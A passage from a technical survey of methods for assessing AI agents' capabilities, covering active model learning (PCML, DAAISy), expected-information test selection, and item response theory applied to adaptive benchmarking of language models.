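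4. It repeats this 1,000 times, exploring the branches with the highest value of Q + √2 × √(ln N / n). Q is the estimated value of a capability at that point, N is the number of visits to the point, and n is the number of times the search has tried that capability there. The square-root term favors branches that the search has neglected.
5. The best choices found form a policy, which the agent executes 25 times.

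PCML starts the next query from one of the states the agent has just reached, favoring those that appear least often in the data. It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have produced nothing new.

Calculating full probability distributions is slow, so Bramblett and colleagues also built a version that samples individual states. It follows only states that are possible under both models, and gives a reward for reaching a state that is possible under only one. If the agent reaches such a state, the other model is ruled out, so there is no need to plan further.

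### Soundness, completeness and convergence

Bramblett and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to a set of transitions, each consisting of a starting state, a capability and a resulting state. A model is complete if it allows every transition in the set, and sound if it allows no others. The aim is a model that is complete for the data collected so far and sound for everything the agent can do. A model that is sound for the collected data alone is undesirable because it never generalizes to an untried state.

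The pessimistic model is sound and complete for the data, while the optimistic model is only complete. (The theorem states that the optimistic model is sound, but the proof shows completeness, which the construction also gives.) Any other model that is complete for the data lies between the two.

If the vocabulary can express the agent's true behavior and the tester has seen every possible outcome of every capability in every state, both models match that behavior. The estimated probabilities also converge on the true ones as the number of samples grows. Seeing every outcome is a hard requirement to meet, because an outcome with a probability of 5% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 25 runs, and one with a probability of 1% has a 78% chance. The two models can therefore match each other and still omit a rare accident. These guarantees describe the result with unlimited data and don't bound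 the error after a given number of queries.

### What PCML found

The tests covered several agents:

- GPT-4.1-mini, moving through a 7 × 7 grid with locked doors, a key and lava
- Llama-3.1-8B, choosing skills for a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup (a setup called SayCan)
- Phi-4-multimodal, stacking three blocks that it saw as images
- a reinforcement-learning agent in the cooking game Overcooked
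- a conventional planner, LAO*, on block stacking and several other planning problems

The language models were small and far behind the frontier of late 2026, so their specific weaknesses are of little current interest. The results are more useful as examples of what an average success rate would hide. The GPT-4.1-mini agent fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the northwest of the grid, but failed when it started in the southwest, close to the key. It reached the northwest only 10% of the time, and picked up a key and opened a door on the way without needing to. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one about 6% of the time, and picked up the whole tower 40% of the time.

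The baseline tester gave the agent random sequences of 30 capabilities and learned from the results the same way PCML did. This is a better comparison than the ones for AIA and QACE because only the choice of queries differs. Bramblett and colleagues measured the average gap between the transition probabilities in the learned model and those in a fresh sample of the agent's behavior. On the grid and in Overcooked, the better version of PCML had a gap about 60% smaller than random testing did. In block stacking with the conventional planner, random testing needed 19 times as many instructions to reach the same accuracy.

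With the robot arm, however, the gap was only about 20% smaller, which Bramblett and colleagues attribute to the agent's extreme randomness. On the block-stacking task with images and on an elevator problem, PCML improved quickly at first and then leveled off. A well-chosen test is less useful when the agent rarely reaches the state the test was meant to reach. The accuracy figures also leave out rules under which the agent never achieves its intent, so they are little help in judging how well PCML predicts outright failure.

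PCML also needs many executions. Each query consists of 25, and PCML needs 20 queries, or 500 executions, just to confirm that it is finding nothing new. The time limit was two days for most problems. What PCML learned about one object did not carry over to others. Bramblett and colleagues tried to learn general rules with placeholders for the objects, as AIA does, but accuracy was poor because the grid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants and not from others with the same connections. The ambiguity from the video games also remains. The LAO* agent always put block A on block C if it could, and otherwise on block B, and PCML cannot tell such a habit from an inability.

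### Agents that change

All of these methods assume that the agent stays the same while the tester collects data. If the agent has changed since an earlier assessment, most of the old model may still be correct, so the tester may not need to start over. DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), a method by Nayyar and colleagues, uses the old model and a short record of the updated agent's behavior to mark the slots that seem to have changed. It then queries the agent about only those slots, in the same way as AIA.

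New abilities are fairly easy to notice because the agent does something that the old model rules out, but lost abilities leave no such trace. For example, if an update means that the planetary rover needs a full battery to collect rock samples, where half a charge used to be enough, a record of successful trips will contain no samples taken at half charge. DAAISy therefore asks the agent to complete tasks in as few steps as possible and compares its plans with the shortest ones under the old model. If the agent now needs more steps, perhaps because it stops to recharge, it has lost some ability. DAAISy then marks the slots of the first action where the two plans differ.

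Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six standard planning problems, with a record of ten actions each. The table shows the average number of queries when half the slots had changed, and how many AIA needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

| Problem | Slots | Queries with DAAISy | Queries with AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 |
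| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 |

DAAISy used between 57% and 81% fewer queries. It needs the fewest after a minor update, and more as the number of changed slots rises. But it is less accurate, because if the short record happens not to conflict with the old model on some slot, DAAISy leaves that slot alone even if the old value is wrong. It recovered nearly correct models of Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the slots had changed. When every slot had changed, its accuracy was at least 50% on all six problems, whereas AIA always found the correct model if allowed to finish. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much change would justify starting over. A tester could use a few queries to check slots that seem unchanged, for the same reason that non-discriminating queries are worthwhile on the ladder of tasks.

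Neither DAAISy nor PCML covers an agent that both behaves randomly and is regularly updated. One surprising response from such an agent might be a sign of change or just an unlucky run. A tester can use Wald's test to distinguish the two, one capability at a time. Checking whether a success rate has dropped from 80% to 50% takes about 16 runs on average when the rate is still 80%. If an agent has 20 capabilities and none have changed, checking them all takes about 320 runs, and with a 5% error rate per test, the tester should expect up to one false alarm.

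## The case for choosing tests by expected information

With Wald's test, a tester can decide when to stop repeating a query, but not which query to run next. Bayesian experimental design covers both decisions. The tester keeps a probability for every hypothesis, runs the query expected to reduce uncertainty the most for the resources it uses, and stops when no query is worth the resources it would use.

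A hypothesis that predicted a result badly becomes less probable but is not eliminated, so one unlucky run cannot permanently rule it out. Likelihood ratios can be used directly to update the probabilities. If the tester initially considers success rates of 50% and 80% equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of the 80% rate raises that rate's probability to 95%.

Lindley introduced the underlying measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He built on Claude Shannon's theory of information and applied the measure to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes optimal design as one of the measure's many uses.

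### Calculating the expected information

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, sixteen have 4 bits, and a single certain hypothesis has none. The expected information gain (EIG) of a pass/fail query is the entropy before the query minus the average entropy after it:

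EIG = H(before) − [P(pass) × H(after a pass) + P(fail) × H(after a failure)]

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, give the same formula for results of any form.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can read spreadsheet formulas, and has two tasks to choose from. One is to repair a broken formula. The other is to book a room on a website that crashes half the time, whatever the agent does.

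| | Repair a formula | Book a room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the agent can read formulas | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a pass if it cannot | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of a pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that it can, after a pass | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average entropy after the query | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Both results are as uncertain as a pass/fail result can be, so a tester who looked for the least predictable result would rate the tasks equally, even though the booking task reveals nothing about formulas. A second way to calculate EIG shows why the tasks differ. The tester takes the uncertainty about the result and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if they already knew which hypothesis was true. This gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the formula task and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the booking task.

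If each hypothesis predicts the result with certainty, the EIG equals the entropy of the result, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict a pass. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = ½, so the best query splits the probability evenly. When all the hypotheses are equally likely, an even split halves the version space.

The two strategies differ when some hypotheses are more likely than others. On the ladder of 15 tasks, suppose similar systems have usually reached levels 9 to 12. The tester gives each of those four levels a probability of 20% and divides the other 20% equally among the remaining twelve. Task 8, the midpoint, has an EIG of only 0.57 bits because the tester already expects a pass, while task 11 has 0.99 bits. If the probabilities are right, always running the most informative task identifies the level in about 3.2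 queries on average instead of four, but a system at level 8 or below takes six or seven queries.

Dividing EIG by cost can again change which test to choose. If the formula task costs $1 per run, it yields 0.53 bits per dollar. A cruder task with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3 yields only 0.12 bits per run, but at 10 cents per run it yields 1.2 bits per dollar.

The tester also has to decide which quantity to learn about. Rainforth and colleagues note that EIG can apply to almost any quantity, including a prediction about future results. If all 16 levels are equally likely and the tester only needs to know whether the system reaches level 12, task 12 resolves all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about that question. Task 8 resolves only 0.31 bits of it, although it is the better query for finding the exact level. Being able to choose the quantity answers much of the objection that Lindley's aim, knowledge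 about the world, is too broad for someone with a practical decision to make.

For pass/fail results, the calculation is a short sum. It takes much more computation when a result is a continuous score or a description of a whole state, because the tester then has to compute an average inside another average. Rainforth and colleagues describe faster methods that avoid much of this computation, but they still list choosing among separate options, rather than along a continuous scale, as a difficulty. Choosing a plan in AIA is this kind of choice, because plans are made up of individual instructions.

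### Measuring several abilities at once

A tester may want to estimate several abilities together, such as planning and web navigation. The classical approach, which is older than Lindley's, uses a matrix to summarize the Fisher information from the items, with a row and a column for each ability. Fisher information measures how much more precise a response makes an estimate of ability. Rainforth and colleagues explain that a matrix cannot be used directly as a score for choosing items, so the tester has to reduce it to one number. The criterion called D-optimality uses the matrix's determinant.

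Suppose the tester has collected 8 units of information about planning and 2 about navigation, from items that each test only one of them. The determinant is 8 × 2 = 16. Another planning item would add 2 units, raising the determinant to 10 × 2 = 20. A navigation item would add only 1 unit but raise the determinant to 8 × 3 = 24. The navigation item is therefore the better choice under D-optimality, while the planning item would be better if the units were just added up. The tester's uncertainty about the two abilities can be drawn as an ellipse whose area is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. The navigation item makes the ellipse 18% smaller, and the planning item makes it 11% smaller.

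The determinant also accounts for items that test both abilities together. If ten tasks each require planning and navigation equally, the matrix contains 10 in all four cells, and the determinant is 10 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 0. The tester has learned a lot about the agent's combined ability, but cannot tell whether a weak result comes from poor planning or poor navigation.

For a linear model with Gaussian uncertainty, D-optimality and EIG select the same item, because EIG is half the logarithm of the ratio of the new determinant to the old one. In most other models, an item's Fisher information depends on the test-taker's true ability, which the tester is trying to find out. Rainforth and colleagues object that substituting the current estimate ignores its uncertainty. EIG instead averages over all possible values of the ability. The difference matters most at the start of a test, when the estimate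 is least reliable.

### Choosing trials for robots

Robots are a natural application because someone has to reset the scene by hand after every trial. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies learned control programs that each attempt many tasks. Changing tasks can mean rearranging the objects or even switching robots, so a tester has to weigh what a new task would reveal against the work of setting it up.

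The method predicts the full distribution of results for every combination of control program and task, and updates these predictions after each trial. It also uses ordinary-language descriptions of the tasks, so a failure to pick up an apple can lower the predicted performance on picking up an orange. It then chooses the trial with the best expected information gain after allowing for cost.

Anwar and colleagues tested this method on four existing sets of results from real robots and simulations, looking up a recorded result instead of running each trial. The method gave clearly better estimates of average performance than random selection, but was only marginally better at predicting the full distribution of results, which it was designed to model. The conference version of the paper reports "a 50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed budget, which presumably means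 the error fell by half.

This is useful evidence for EIG because the baseline was random selection, but it covers only recorded trials. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply active testing to physical robots whose performance depends on combinations of many task factors. Ten factors with three settings each would give 59,049 combinations, far too many to try.

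### Mapping mathematical capabilities

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models with a method called ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation). ACE used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving differential equations, and to write 8,529 tasks, about 109 per capability. A second program used each capability's description to place it on a two-dimensional map, with related capabilities close together.

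ACE then uses a Gaussian process to model the tested system's score as a smooth surface over this map. The model gives each untested capability an estimated score and a variance, which is larger for capabilities further from those already tested. If the noise is the same everywhere, the capability with the largest variance also has the highest EIG about the surface. Afkanpour and colleagues compared choosing that capability with choosing the one expected to most reduce the average variance across all the untested ones.

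They tried both rules on the scores of o3-mini, with half the capabilities available for selection and the other half held back to check the predictions. Both rules started from two random capabilities and reduced the prediction error at a similar rate, but the rule based on average variance reduced the uncertainty faster. One likely reason is that the most uncertain point often lies at the edge of the map, where it has few neighbors, so testing it reveals little about other points. A tester who wants accurate predictions everywhere should choose tests by how much they are expected to reveal about the whole map.

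The experiment only weakly supports adaptive selection. It compares two active rules but doesn't compare either with random selection, so the benefit of either is unknown. The choices may also barely depend on the responses. The variance formula contains the positions of the tested capabilities and the noise level, but not the scores. Scores can affect the order only through settings that the tester re-estimates, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance. With those settings fixed, the tester could write down the whole order in advance, as in a fixed test suite. Each chosen capability also takes about 109 queries to test, so even ten capabilities require over a thousand.

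Letting a model write the tests introduces errors. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 tasks by hand and found eight with wrong reference solutions. The automatic check caught seven of the eight but also rejected 14 correct solutions. Many tasks for the same capability were very similar, which would make a score look more reliable than it is.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

All these calculations average over the tester's hypotheses, so they can go wrong if none of the hypotheses is true. Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive design is especially vulnerable because the tester uses the same model to choose which data to collect and to interpret them. Suppose a tester assumes that an agent's score changes linearly with document length. Then the shortest and longest documents are always the most informative, whatever the tester believed at the start. If the agent struggles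 only with medium-length documents, the tester will miss the problem because they never test one.

A related failure can happen even when the tester's language can express the truth. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) studied a learner that had to discover a rule, such as "multiples of 4," by asking whether individual numbers from 0 to 100 fit it. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed hypotheses in the form of short programs. The learner discarded programs that conflicted with an answer and requested new ones when too few remained.

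The study compared three ways to choose the next number: the number with the highest expected information gain (EIG), a random number, and a number that fits the learner's current best hypothesis (a "positive test"). The table shows the total number of queries for each group of four rules, with a limit of 50 queries per rule.

| Rules | EIG | Positive tests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as "odd numbers" | 23 | 14 | 11 |
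| Medium, such as "multiples of 3 or 7" | 43 | 73 for three rules; one unfinished | 58 |
| Hard, such as "digits sum to less than 8" | 74 for two rules; two unfinished | All four unfinished | 41 for one rule; three unfinished |

On the easy rules, EIG needed about twice as many queries as random choice. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this to a "support-mismatch trap". EIG selects borderline numbers, whose answers rule out many programs at once. The language model then has to propose replacements that fit an unusual set of answers, and these are often invalid or too specific. Positive tests stay with examples for which the language model proposes sensible programs, but they rarely expose a hypothesis that is too narrow, which is why EIG did better on the medium and hard rules.

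In one of their recorded runs, the rule was "multiples of 4," and EIG selected 64 and then 32, both of which fit. The learner then gave "powers of 2" a probability that rounded to 100%, and it took three more queries before the number 36 corrected the mistake. A tester who stopped at the paper's threshold of 95% confidence would have accepted the wrong rule after two queries.

The generator may be only partly to blame for this run. The learner's scoring formula also favors narrow rules. Each positive answer counts 26/7, or about 3.7, times as strongly for "powers of 2" as for "multiples of 4," because 7 numbers in the range fit the former and 26 fit the latter. This weighting would make sense if someone had drawn the examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule. But the learner chose 64 and 32 itself, and both rules predicted a yes, so by the ordinary Bayesian calculation these answers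 should not have favored either rule. The experiment does not separate this effect from the generator's failures, and it gives only one count per rule and method, with no measure of variation.

Chari and Pattanaik suggest several remedies, which they have not tested. A tester could penalize queries that are likely to leave the generator without good proposals, keep a more systematic backup source of hypotheses, or begin with positive tests and switch to EIG when progress stalls. AIA avoids the problem by filling in one slot at a time, so it can reach every model its vocabulary can express without needing a generator to propose it. A Bayesian tester can also set aside some probability for "none of these" and run some queries for which all the current hypotheses predict the same result. Those queries have no expected information under the current hypotheses, so a tester who follows EIG strictly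 will never run them.

### Tests that only make later tests possible

The other criticism applies even if the hypotheses and probabilities are perfect. Testers usually calculate the EIG of the next query alone. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, point out that some actions reveal nothing at the time but make a decisive test possible later. A scientist may have to build a microscope before looking at a cell, and the tester of a shopping agent may have to build a mock shop. Such actions have an EIG of zero, so any query that reveals something ranks above them, even if it reveals very little and the construction takes few resources.

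A small version of their argument shows how much this can cost. Suppose the tester wants to answer a yes/no question and can run a $1 query that gives the right answer 51% of the time. The tester could instead spend $7 on two construction steps at $3 each and a $1 query that then gives the exact answer. The weak query gives about 0.0003 bits of information and the first construction step gives none, so a tester who looks only one step ahead keeps buying the weak query. By Wald's formula, reaching 95% confidence this way takes about 3,300 runs on average, or $3,300.

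Looking two or three steps ahead would solve this example, but not a version with a longer chain of construction steps. Hassoon and Dredze prove that, however large a fixed number of steps a tester looks ahead, its cost can exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor on some problems. Earlier theorems guarantee that choosing one step at a time comes within a fixed factor of the best strategy in many problems, but they assume that every query is available from the start.

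Hassoon and Dredze also propose a solution, a planner called CG-Plan. For each possible action, it estimates how much of the budget answering the question would still use, by adding the minimum needed for the remaining construction steps to the amount needed for the measurements that would follow. It compares this with the amount needed to answer the question directly and takes the route that uses less. In simulations with hidden logic circuits, a chain of two construction steps and a budget of 30 units, CG-Plan answered the question correctly in all 100 circuits, using 9.2 units on average. One-step EIG never built anything and failed in all 100.

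These circuits were designed to produce the failure, and Hassoon and Dredze say the circuits do not show how often it occurs in practice. When they made the direct measurements informative enough, one-step EIG succeeded every time and used less of the budget than CG-Plan. Occasional random actions worked poorly compared with planning. A planner that acted at random 10% of the time found the answer only with a budget ten times larger, and it used 11 to 19 times as much of that budget as CG-Plan did.

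Defenders of EIG can reply that the problem is looking only one step ahead, which Lindley's measure does not require. Anwar and colleagues themselves found that one step is often not enough. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network on simulated experiments before the test, so that it chooses queries that maximize the total information from the sequence. These networks have chosen better experiments than the one-step approach, and they take almost no time to select each query. However, they need a good simulator of the system under test, and long sequences are still difficult.

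Another option is Monte Carlo tree search, which PCML uses to plan up to 20 instructions ahead. In Hassoon and Dredze's simulations, it solved problems involving two construction steps with 300 simulated sequences per decision, at almost the same cost as CG-Plan, but needed 3,000 sequences per decision for problems involving five steps.

The problem also depends on what counts as one query. In AIA, a query is a whole plan, so the planner automatically includes any preparatory steps. Preparation causes trouble when it happens outside the query, as with a mock shop that the tester builds once and uses for many tasks. A tester who knows that the purchase tasks require the shop can add the effort of building it to the effort of running those tasks, then compare the total with the alternatives. It is harder to decide whether to build something when nobody knows which tests it will make possible.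 Neither CG-Plan nor the tree search had to make that decision, because Hassoon and Dredze gave both of them complete information about what each construction step would make possible.

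## The case for adaptive ability tests

An adaptive ability test simplifies the search by assuming that one number, the system's ability, determines its chance of passing each item. The hypotheses are the possible values of that number, so the tester doesn't need a planner or a language model to generate them. The most informative item is usually one the system seems to have a roughly even chance of passing.

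Frederic Lord, of the American testing company Educational Testing Service, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch worked independently on the theory behind these tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Allan Birnbaum set out the more general logistic models in 1968. The GRE and GMAT, two graduate admissions tests, have used adaptive testing for years.

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), among the method's current advocates, argue in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that testing students and testing AI systems are the same problem. In both cases, the tester has a table of which test-takers passed which items, with most entries missing. They consider predicting the missing entries "largely solved." They also complain that AI evaluators have borrowed psychometrics' estimation methods but skipped most of the checks that normally go with them.

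### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory places systems and items on the same scale, where 0 is usually the average ability of the systems used for calibration. In the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, each item has a difficulty b. A system with ability θ passes it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if the system's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units above.

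The two-parameter model also gives each item a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a discrimination of 2, a system one unit above the item passes 88% of the time instead of 73%. If the discrimination is 0, every system has the same chance of passing, so the item can't measure ability. As discrimination increases, the model approaches the strict ladder of 15 tasks. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing by guessing, such as 25% on a question with four options.

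Discrimination affects how the tester scores a system. In the Rasch model, two systems that attempt the same items and pass the same number always get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, passing a more discriminating item counts for more. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe two language models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder puzzles, which also discriminated better.

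There is some evidence that such differences are real. When Li and colleagues ranked models on two related sets of math problems, the rank correlation between the sets was 0.74 for estimated ability and only 0.50 for raw scores. Two sets of chemistry questions gave a similar result, but Li and colleagues report no other pairs.

### How informative an item is

For the one- and two-parameter models, the Fisher information of an item is

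I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The tester adds up the information from all the items given so far. The standard error (typical error) of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. The table shows four kinds of item for a system with an ability of 0.

| Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of a pass | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 40 |
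| 3 | 1 | 4.7% | 0.045 | about 220 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.010 | about 1,000 |

Items of difficulty 3 are inefficient because the system almost always fails them. Doubling the discrimination makes a well-matched item four times as informative but a badly matched one less informative. Once the difficulty is more than about 1.7 units from the system's ability, the item with a discrimination of 1 is the better choice. A 25% chance of guessing the right answer lowers the information in the first row from 0.25 to 0.15, so the tester would need 67 items instead of 40.

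### Running the test

Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, follows the standard procedure:

1. Calibrate the item bank, using the responses of systems tested earlier to estimate each item's properties. ATLAS used between 3,467 and 4,680 language models for each of five benchmarks.
2. Start with an estimated ability of 0 and give the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
3. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate. ATLAS then picks at random from the five most informative, so that it does not rely too heavily on one type of item.
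4. Update the estimate. ATLAS uses the average of all possible abilities, weighted by their probabilities given the responses so far.
5. Stop when the standard error reaches a target. Li and colleagues tried targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

Calibration requires by far the most queries, although the tester can reuse the results. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calculate an item's difficulty as ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the average score of earlier systems on that item. An item that half of them passed has a difficulty of 0, and one that 5% passed has a difficulty of 2.9. They estimate that calibration saves as many queries as it used after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Truong and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to predict each item's difficulty, so new items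 do not need a trial run.

The ability estimate is least reliable at the start of a test, so a tester can save the most discriminating items for later, when the estimate is accurate enough to match them to the system's ability.

### Making abilities less likely instead of eliminating them

Suppose a system could have any of five abilities, all equally likely at first. It passes an item of difficulty 0 and then fails an item of difficulty 1, both with a discrimination of 1. After each result, the tester multiplies the probability of each ability by the chance that a system with that ability would get that result, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%.

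| Ability | At the start | After the pass | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| −1 | 20% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| 0 | 20% | 20.0% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 29.2% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 35.2% | 18.0% |

No ability is eliminated, and the probability of the lowest one even rises again after the failure. If both items had a discrimination of 10, the same responses would effectively eliminate every ability except 0 and 1, leaving those two with 50% each and every other ability with less than 0.01%.

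An adaptive ability test gives the tester a much less detailed description of the system than AIA does. An ability estimate predicts how often a robot will complete deliveries of a given difficulty, but not whether it will put frozen food in an ordinary bag. The list of hypotheses also can't become empty the way a version space can, because some ability will always fit the responses best. The tester therefore needs separate checks to find out whether the model fits at all.

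### Matching the stopping rule to the decision

Halving the standard error takes four times as much information. With well-matched items of discrimination 1, it takes 45 items to reach a standard error of 0.3, 100 to reach 0.2 and 400 to reach 0.1. A tester should therefore not aim for more precision than the decision requires.

Balkır and colleagues stop testing once they are confident of the ranking. For two systems next to each other in the ranking, they divide the difference in estimated ability by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. They convert the result into the probability that the higher-ranked system is really better, and stop testing the pair when this exceeds 97.5%. If the estimates are one unit apart, 40 well-matched items per system give a probability of 98.7%, which is enough to stop. If they are 0.2 units apart, the tester needs about 770 items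 per system, and can report a tie if the budget runs out first. If one system is cheaper to run, the rule tends to give it more items, since testing either system reduces the uncertainty about their order. Balkır and colleagues also adapted the model to scores between 0 and 1, so it can be used for tasks such as summarization and translation.

If the tester only needs to know whether a system is above a required ability level, the best items are those most informative at that level, and Wald's sequential test can serve as the stopping rule.

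### Whether one ability is enough

The models above assume that a single ability explains the results. If a suite measures both planning and web navigation, and the navigation items discriminate better, the test will mostly select navigation items. The standard error for the supposedly general ability will then be small, even though the results provide little information about planning.

To check this assumption, testers examine the residuals, which are the differences between the actual results and the model's predicted probabilities. If one ability is enough to explain the results, the residuals should look like random noise. Testers use principal component analysis to look for a shared pattern, which would suggest a second ability. Li and colleagues instead used an overall index of misfit called RMSEA, for which values below 0.08 are conventionally acceptable. The values for their five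 benchmarks were between 0.044 and 0.069.

Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation across benchmarks. This result supports a broad ability scale, but the study used each benchmark's total score, so it does not show that the items within each benchmark measure one ability.

Adaptive testing may be harder on agent tasks. If one ability explains the results on Online Mind2Web and the tasks are of medium difficulty, Ndzomga's average correlation of 0.03 between tasks implies only about 0.03 units of information per task. Reaching a standard error of 0.32 would then take more than 300 tasks, which is more than the suite contains. Some tasks may discriminate much better than average, and an adaptive test would select those, but the low correlation means it has less information to draw on.

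The usual reply is to use a multidimensional model, which estimates several abilities and can select items by D-optimality. The tester then has to decide how many abilities there are and estimate many more item properties. Li and colleagues note that one earlier method, TinyBenchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. They report RMSEA values in the hundreds for it, so high that the estimation or the index itself probably failed. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applies these models to student grades. In its simulated data with two abilities, even a multidimensional model flagged an average of 46 of 190 pairs of courses as related in ways the abilities did not explain.

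### Items that have more than ability in common

The second assumption, local independence, is that two systems of equal ability have the same chance of passing an item, regardless of how they did on the other items. Questions about the same passage or written from the same template often violate it. A system that misreads the passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, and the tester will count one misunderstanding as several pieces of evidence.

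The standard check, Yen's Q3, is the correlation between the residuals of two items across all the systems tested. A common rule flags pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* uses this rule but acknowledges that no single cut-off suits every test. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the cut-off by simulating data in which the items are independent and finding the value that only 5% of pairs exceed.

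Li and colleagues report Q3 for AI benchmarks, although Truong and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no study had done so. Average Q3 values range from 0.002 to 0.011, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs exceed the 0.2 threshold. They conclude that the local independence assumption holds reasonably well.

Even correlations this small reduce the information a test provides. If n equally informative items have an average residual correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent items. At ρ = 0.011, 40 items are equivalent to 28 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.38. At that correlation, even a very long test can't provide more information than 1/0.011, or about 91, independent items. Testers can use this formula to discount the information before calculating the standard error. They can also drop one item from each flagged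 pair, or score the pair as a single item.

### Items that work differently for different systems

Adaptive tests also assume that an item's properties are the same for every system, which makes scores comparable even when systems have answered different items. This assumption fails if, for example, one family of models saw the item during training, because the item is then easier for that family than its calibrated difficulty indicates. The standard error does not account for this, so the scores for every model in the family can be wrong even when the standard error is small.

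Psychometricians call the problem differential item functioning and check for it by comparing groups with the same estimated ability. If two model families have the same estimated ability, but one passes an item 80% of the time and the other 50%, the item also measures something besides that ability. Truong and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, because models differ so much in architecture and training data, but they say nobody has tested for it across model families.

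Li and colleagues calibrated a bank of science questions without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used it to test those models. With a target standard error of 0.1, the average error in estimated ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random group of models. This suggests that the calibration holds for that family, but it is only indirect evidence that it would hold for stronger models.

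Faulty items are a more basic problem. According to Truong and colleagues, about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, contain errors. One answer key accepted "$7" but not "$7.00." Removing the faulty items moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place out of 11. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes statistical checks for finding such items. On some benchmarks, up to 84% of the items flagged by these checks had real problems.

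### Unusual systems and overstated precision

An item bank may be sound but unsuitable for a particular system. Person-fit checks, named after their use on people, identify systems with improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. One version takes the squared difference between each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the predicted probability of success, P, divides it by P × (1 − P), and averages over the items. The average should be close to 1. Failing an item with a 95% chance of success adds 19 to the sum being averaged, while passing it adds about 0.05.

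Adaptive selection makes this check much weaker. If the system has a 50% chance of getting each item right, each result contributes 1, so the average is 1 however the system responds. A system with a strange weakness on easy tasks would look normal. The tester therefore has to include some items that seem too easy or too hard. ATLAS makes this difficult at the easy end because it removes items that more than 95% of the calibration models got right.

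Comparing the estimates with full-test results is the most direct check of the reported precision. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, ATLAS used an average of 41 items per model, with a target standard error of 0.1. Since every model answered at least 30 items, at most about 2% of models could have reached the 500-item limit, so nearly all must have met the target. If the standard errors were right, the average error would be about 0.08, but the average difference from the full-test ability was 0.157, almost twice as large.

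The average Q3 on HellaSwag was 0.004, which would raise the standard error only from 0.1 to 0.11. Selection is another likely cause, because a test that keeps choosing the items with the highest estimated information will favor those whose discrimination the calibration happened to overestimate. The chosen items may also be more closely related to each other than average. Testers who have full results for some models outside the calibration group can measure this gap and increase the reported standard errors to match.

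## Results of adaptive ability tests on language models

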